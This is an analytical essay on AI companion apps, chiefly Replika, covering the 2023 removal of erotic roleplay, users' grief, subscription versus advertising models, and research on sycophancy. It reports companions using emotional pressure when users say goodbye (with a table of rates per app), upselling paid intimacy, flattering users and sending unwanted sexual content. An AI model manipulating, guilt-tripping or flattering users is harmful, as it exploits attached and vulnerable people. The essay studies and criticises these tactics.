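According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika on 3 February to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It tightened its age checks and also removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature for flirting and sexting, in every country. Companions that had played along now replied "let's change the subject".

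About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. On Reddit, some described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version. The Italian case continued, and in 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for processing personal data without a legal basis and failing to check users' ages properly.

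Brooks wrote about the episode in his February 2023 essay, while the feature was still missing. He took the grief as a sign that the product worked as advertised, since Luka had sold people a companion they could grow attached to. For Brooks, this raises the question of whether a company may change such a product whenever it likes. Someone whose favourite biscuit changes can buy another brand, but a Replika user who had spent two years talking to a companion could not get that companion from another company.

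To test how unusual this attachment is, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever and to rate how much they would mourn each one, out of 100. Replika averaged 64, and only a pet scored higher, at 75. A favourite game character averaged 55 and a favourite brand 47.

The researchers also analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Positive posts rose too, from 24 to 60, because the forums became much busier. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022 and also fell after a different Replika update in June 2023.

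The update clearly upset people, but it is harder to say how many or how badly. The posts came from 3,784 people, when Replika had about 2.5 million active users, and people with a grievance are more likely to post. Software classified the emotions in the posts. Sadness was not clearly more common than anger, so some of the apparent mourning may have been annoyance from customers who had paid for a feature and lost it.

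Changes to AI companions other than Replika have also distressed users. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes research on 30 disruptions to AI companions across several platforms. Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings immediately afterwards. Some of these reactions were worse when users had little support through the change, which suggests that companies could reduce the harm by giving notice and help.

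### What a company owes to attached users

Users often become attached to a chatbot well after they sign up. Brooks opens *The sociopath in your pocket*, a June 2025 essay from his newsletter, with a woman called Bel, who slowly falls in love with Cy as conversation wears away her reservations. A company could argue that users accepted its terms when they signed up, but people who become attached this gradually agree to those terms long before they have much to lose.

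Companies may still have good reason to change their companions. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, cite a study by Namvarpour and colleagues that found roughly 800 app-store reports of Replika companions introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. Some users were grieving for behaviour that others had been trying to escape. A rule against changing companions would have protected the unwanted behaviour as well as the behaviour users missed, and it would not have addressed the regulator's concern about children.

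Luka could have offered existing adult users the old version from the start, instead of seven weeks later. That would have spared many of them the loss, if the age checks worked.

Governments can also take companions away. In *Artificial Intimacy News #19*, Brooks reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had shut off emotional interaction in their chatbots shortly before new Chinese rules took effect on 15 July. He noted an apparently considerable backlash from users. No promise from a company could have protected them. A regulator that wants to protect people from attachment has to consider those who are already attached, perhaps by allowing a longer transition.

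### Paying with money or with attention

Brooks thinks it is better for people to pay for a companion by subscription than to get it free from a company funded by advertising. Part of his reason is privacy, since people tell a virtual friend things that advertisers would want to know. The way each business makes money also supports his view. A Replika subscriber who chats for ten minutes a day pays the same as one who chats for three hours. Advertisers pay for attention, so a company that relies on them makes money from every extra hour. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three US cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much from the kind of advertising used on social media.

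The privacy argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can charge users and still share their data. According to *Replika*, Mozilla's privacy review of the app, the company may share some personal information for targeted advertising unless users opt out, although this doesn't include the contents of their chats.

Subscriptions also give companies a reason to encourage attachment. When Brooks asked his companion Hope about love and lust, Hope seemed enthusiastic and invited him to pay US$69.99 a year for a deeper emotional connection and sexual conversation. Muldoon and Parke call this an "emotional upselling loop", in which an app deepens a user's attachment and then charges for more intimacy. In one example, users received voice messages they had to pay to hear, with a note that it felt "a bit intimate" to send one for the first time. Brooks was doing research and could laugh off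 the offer, but someone already in love would find that much harder.

Muldoon and Parke use the term "cruel companionship" for attachment to a product that can't meet a person's emotional needs but makes them more dependent on it. They argue that a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. Their theoretical article shows that companies have this incentive but doesn't measure how often they act on it.

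### When users try to leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often companion apps use emotional pressure to keep users from leaving. They had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers counted the replies that pressured it to stay. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon. Others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user by the arm.

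| App | Carried adverts | Sold premium add-ons | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The two worst apps carried adverts, as one would expect from Brooks's argument. But Chai also carried adverts, and it pressured users less often than Replika or Character.AI, which had none. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from the effects of their other differences. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), so its clean record may be due more to that purpose than to how it makes money.

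The researchers then tested whether this pressure keeps people talking. They had 1,161 people chat with a chatbot for fifteen minutes and say goodbye, and randomly assigned the chatbot's reply. People who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98. Pleading kept people for 42 seconds, and a reply that described grabbing their arm kept them for 63.

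Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain why people kept talking. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. One person whose chatbot had just "grabbed" them suggested talking again after eight that evening. This fits Brooks's view that people treat anything they can talk to as human, and it shows how a company can take advantage of users' politeness.

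An extra minute or so is not much, and users said goodbye in only about 12% to 23% of the ordinary conversations the researchers examined, though more often in long ones. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, which ought to worry a business that needs its customers to renew. Replika depends on subscriptions but still responded manipulatively to nearly a third of goodbyes, so charging users is not enough to stop a company from manipulating them when they try to end a conversation.

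Brooks's preference for subscriptions still makes sense, but it leaves out people who can't afford one. He made his "social media on steroids" prediction in response to an item in *Artificial Intimacy News #18* about OpenAI's plan to put adverts in the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT. Workers under financial strain, like the migrants whose use of AI companions he welcomed in the same issue, are among the people most likely to use the versions with adverts.

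### A partner who always agrees

Attachment could also affect how users treat other people. Brooks thinks some apps are selling guaranteed validation, which didn't appeal to him. In Quillette he wrote that the sexual companions he tried seemed designed to prop up "a certain kind of virginal male ego". He described their messages during the day as "narcissistic supply", the steady admiration a vain person craves. He admitted he knew little about how virtual boyfriend apps differed.

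In his March 2026 interview with Becher, Brooks suggested that flattery might change how people see themselves. One possibility, he said, was that "everybody suddenly thinks they're a 10 because their conversational agent said so". People learn roughly whom they can attract by seeing who shows interest and who turns them down. A man whose chatbot tells him every night that he is irresistible may discount rejections and, thinking he can do better, pass over a woman who likes him.

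He might also come to expect too much of a partner. A virtual girlfriend is never tired after work and never tells him he was rude to her mother. Muldoon and Parke worry that men who get used to this will expect real women to be as accommodating, and that women will do even more of the emotional work in relationships. But they also cite research by Depounti and colleagues in which male Replika users enjoyed training an ideal girlfriend but wanted her to be a little spontaneous and sassy, so complete agreement may bore other men, as it bored Brooks.

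A virtual partner doesn't have to be agreeable. In his 2021 Los Angeles Times essay *What virtual reality and artificial intelligence will mean for sex*, Brooks described LovePlus, a Nintendo game in which players have to treat a virtual girlfriend well to keep her interested. A player who turns up late for a date or forgets her birthday is penalized. Hope, by contrast, didn't mind being ignored for years. Designers choose how a virtual partner responds to neglect, and a company that wants people to keep paying may not choose to build one that gets upset.

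In the 2021 essay, Brooks mainly defended sexual technology. He mentioned the concern that treating objects like humans might lead people to treat some humans like objects, but he sided with "the machines and against the puritans". He thought artificial intimacy could make sexuality more relaxed, inclusive and humane, if societies were mature enough to give it a chance. His remark about everybody being a 10 is gloomier, but he offered it only as a possibility, so he may not have changed his mind.

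### Whether habits carry over to people

All of these fears depend on the assumption that what people do with a chatbot, or receive from it, affects how they behave with each other. Brooks questioned that assumption in 2024 while discussing a hopeful version of it. Some people want sexual technology to make users negotiate consent because they believe this will make users better at negotiating it with human partners. Brooks replied that they were assuming "without evidence" that people will do with other humans what their bots make them do.

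Brooks's point also applies to the fear that bossing a chatbot about makes a man more demanding. Nobody can assume that it does if nobody has shown that asking one for consent makes him more considerate. Brooks has been fairly consistent on this. In 2026 he responded to an essay by Luke Brunning on the loss of intimacy skills by calling the matter "an open empirical question" that needs more well-designed research. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) similarly presents the ways companions might damage users' relationships with other people as speculative hypotheses for researchers to test.

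In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that flattered people and took their side with one that didn't. Participants considered a conflict with another person, then said how willing they were to try to repair it. Willingness was 28% lower with the flattering chatbot when participants read a hypothetical chat, and 10% lower when they had a live one. This may be partly because the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

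So a chatbot's flattery can affect how people intend to treat someone else, at least straight after a conversation. The experiments didn't measure whether anybody actually apologised, whether a relationship suffered, or what people expect of a partner after months with an agreeable companion. The effect was smaller in the live chat, which is closer to ordinary use. AI can also have the opposite effect when people use it differently, as in Dunn's experiment on preparing for difficult conversations.

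Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that gives users what they rate highly could therefore end up with a flattering companion without intending to manipulate anyone. A better test of Brooks's concern would be to randomly assign people to an agreeable companion or one that sometimes disagrees, follow them for several months, and ask their partners and friends whether they had become harder to get along with.

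### How far Brooks has answered his critic

In her 2021 review of Brooks's book, Kucirkova wrote that it neglected social issues including sexual inequality and toxic masculinity. She thought his comparisons with other animals risked reducing intimacy to physical pleasure, when people also want understanding, empathy and a sense of belonging. She also thought he underestimated how long people would take to let these technologies into their intimate lives. That last criticism has not held up well, as Becher puts Replika's users at about 40 million.

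Brooks answers some of the remaining points in his later essays, which are much more concerned with conversation and loneliness than with sex. He also asks what companies should be allowed to do to people who have grown attached to a product. He questions whether Luka should have been free to change its users' companions, but he doesn't work out what notice it owed them or when safety should come first. He has gone less far on sexual inequality. In the Quillette essay, he makes fun of the men whose egos these apps flatter but doesn't discuss the women those men may go on to date.
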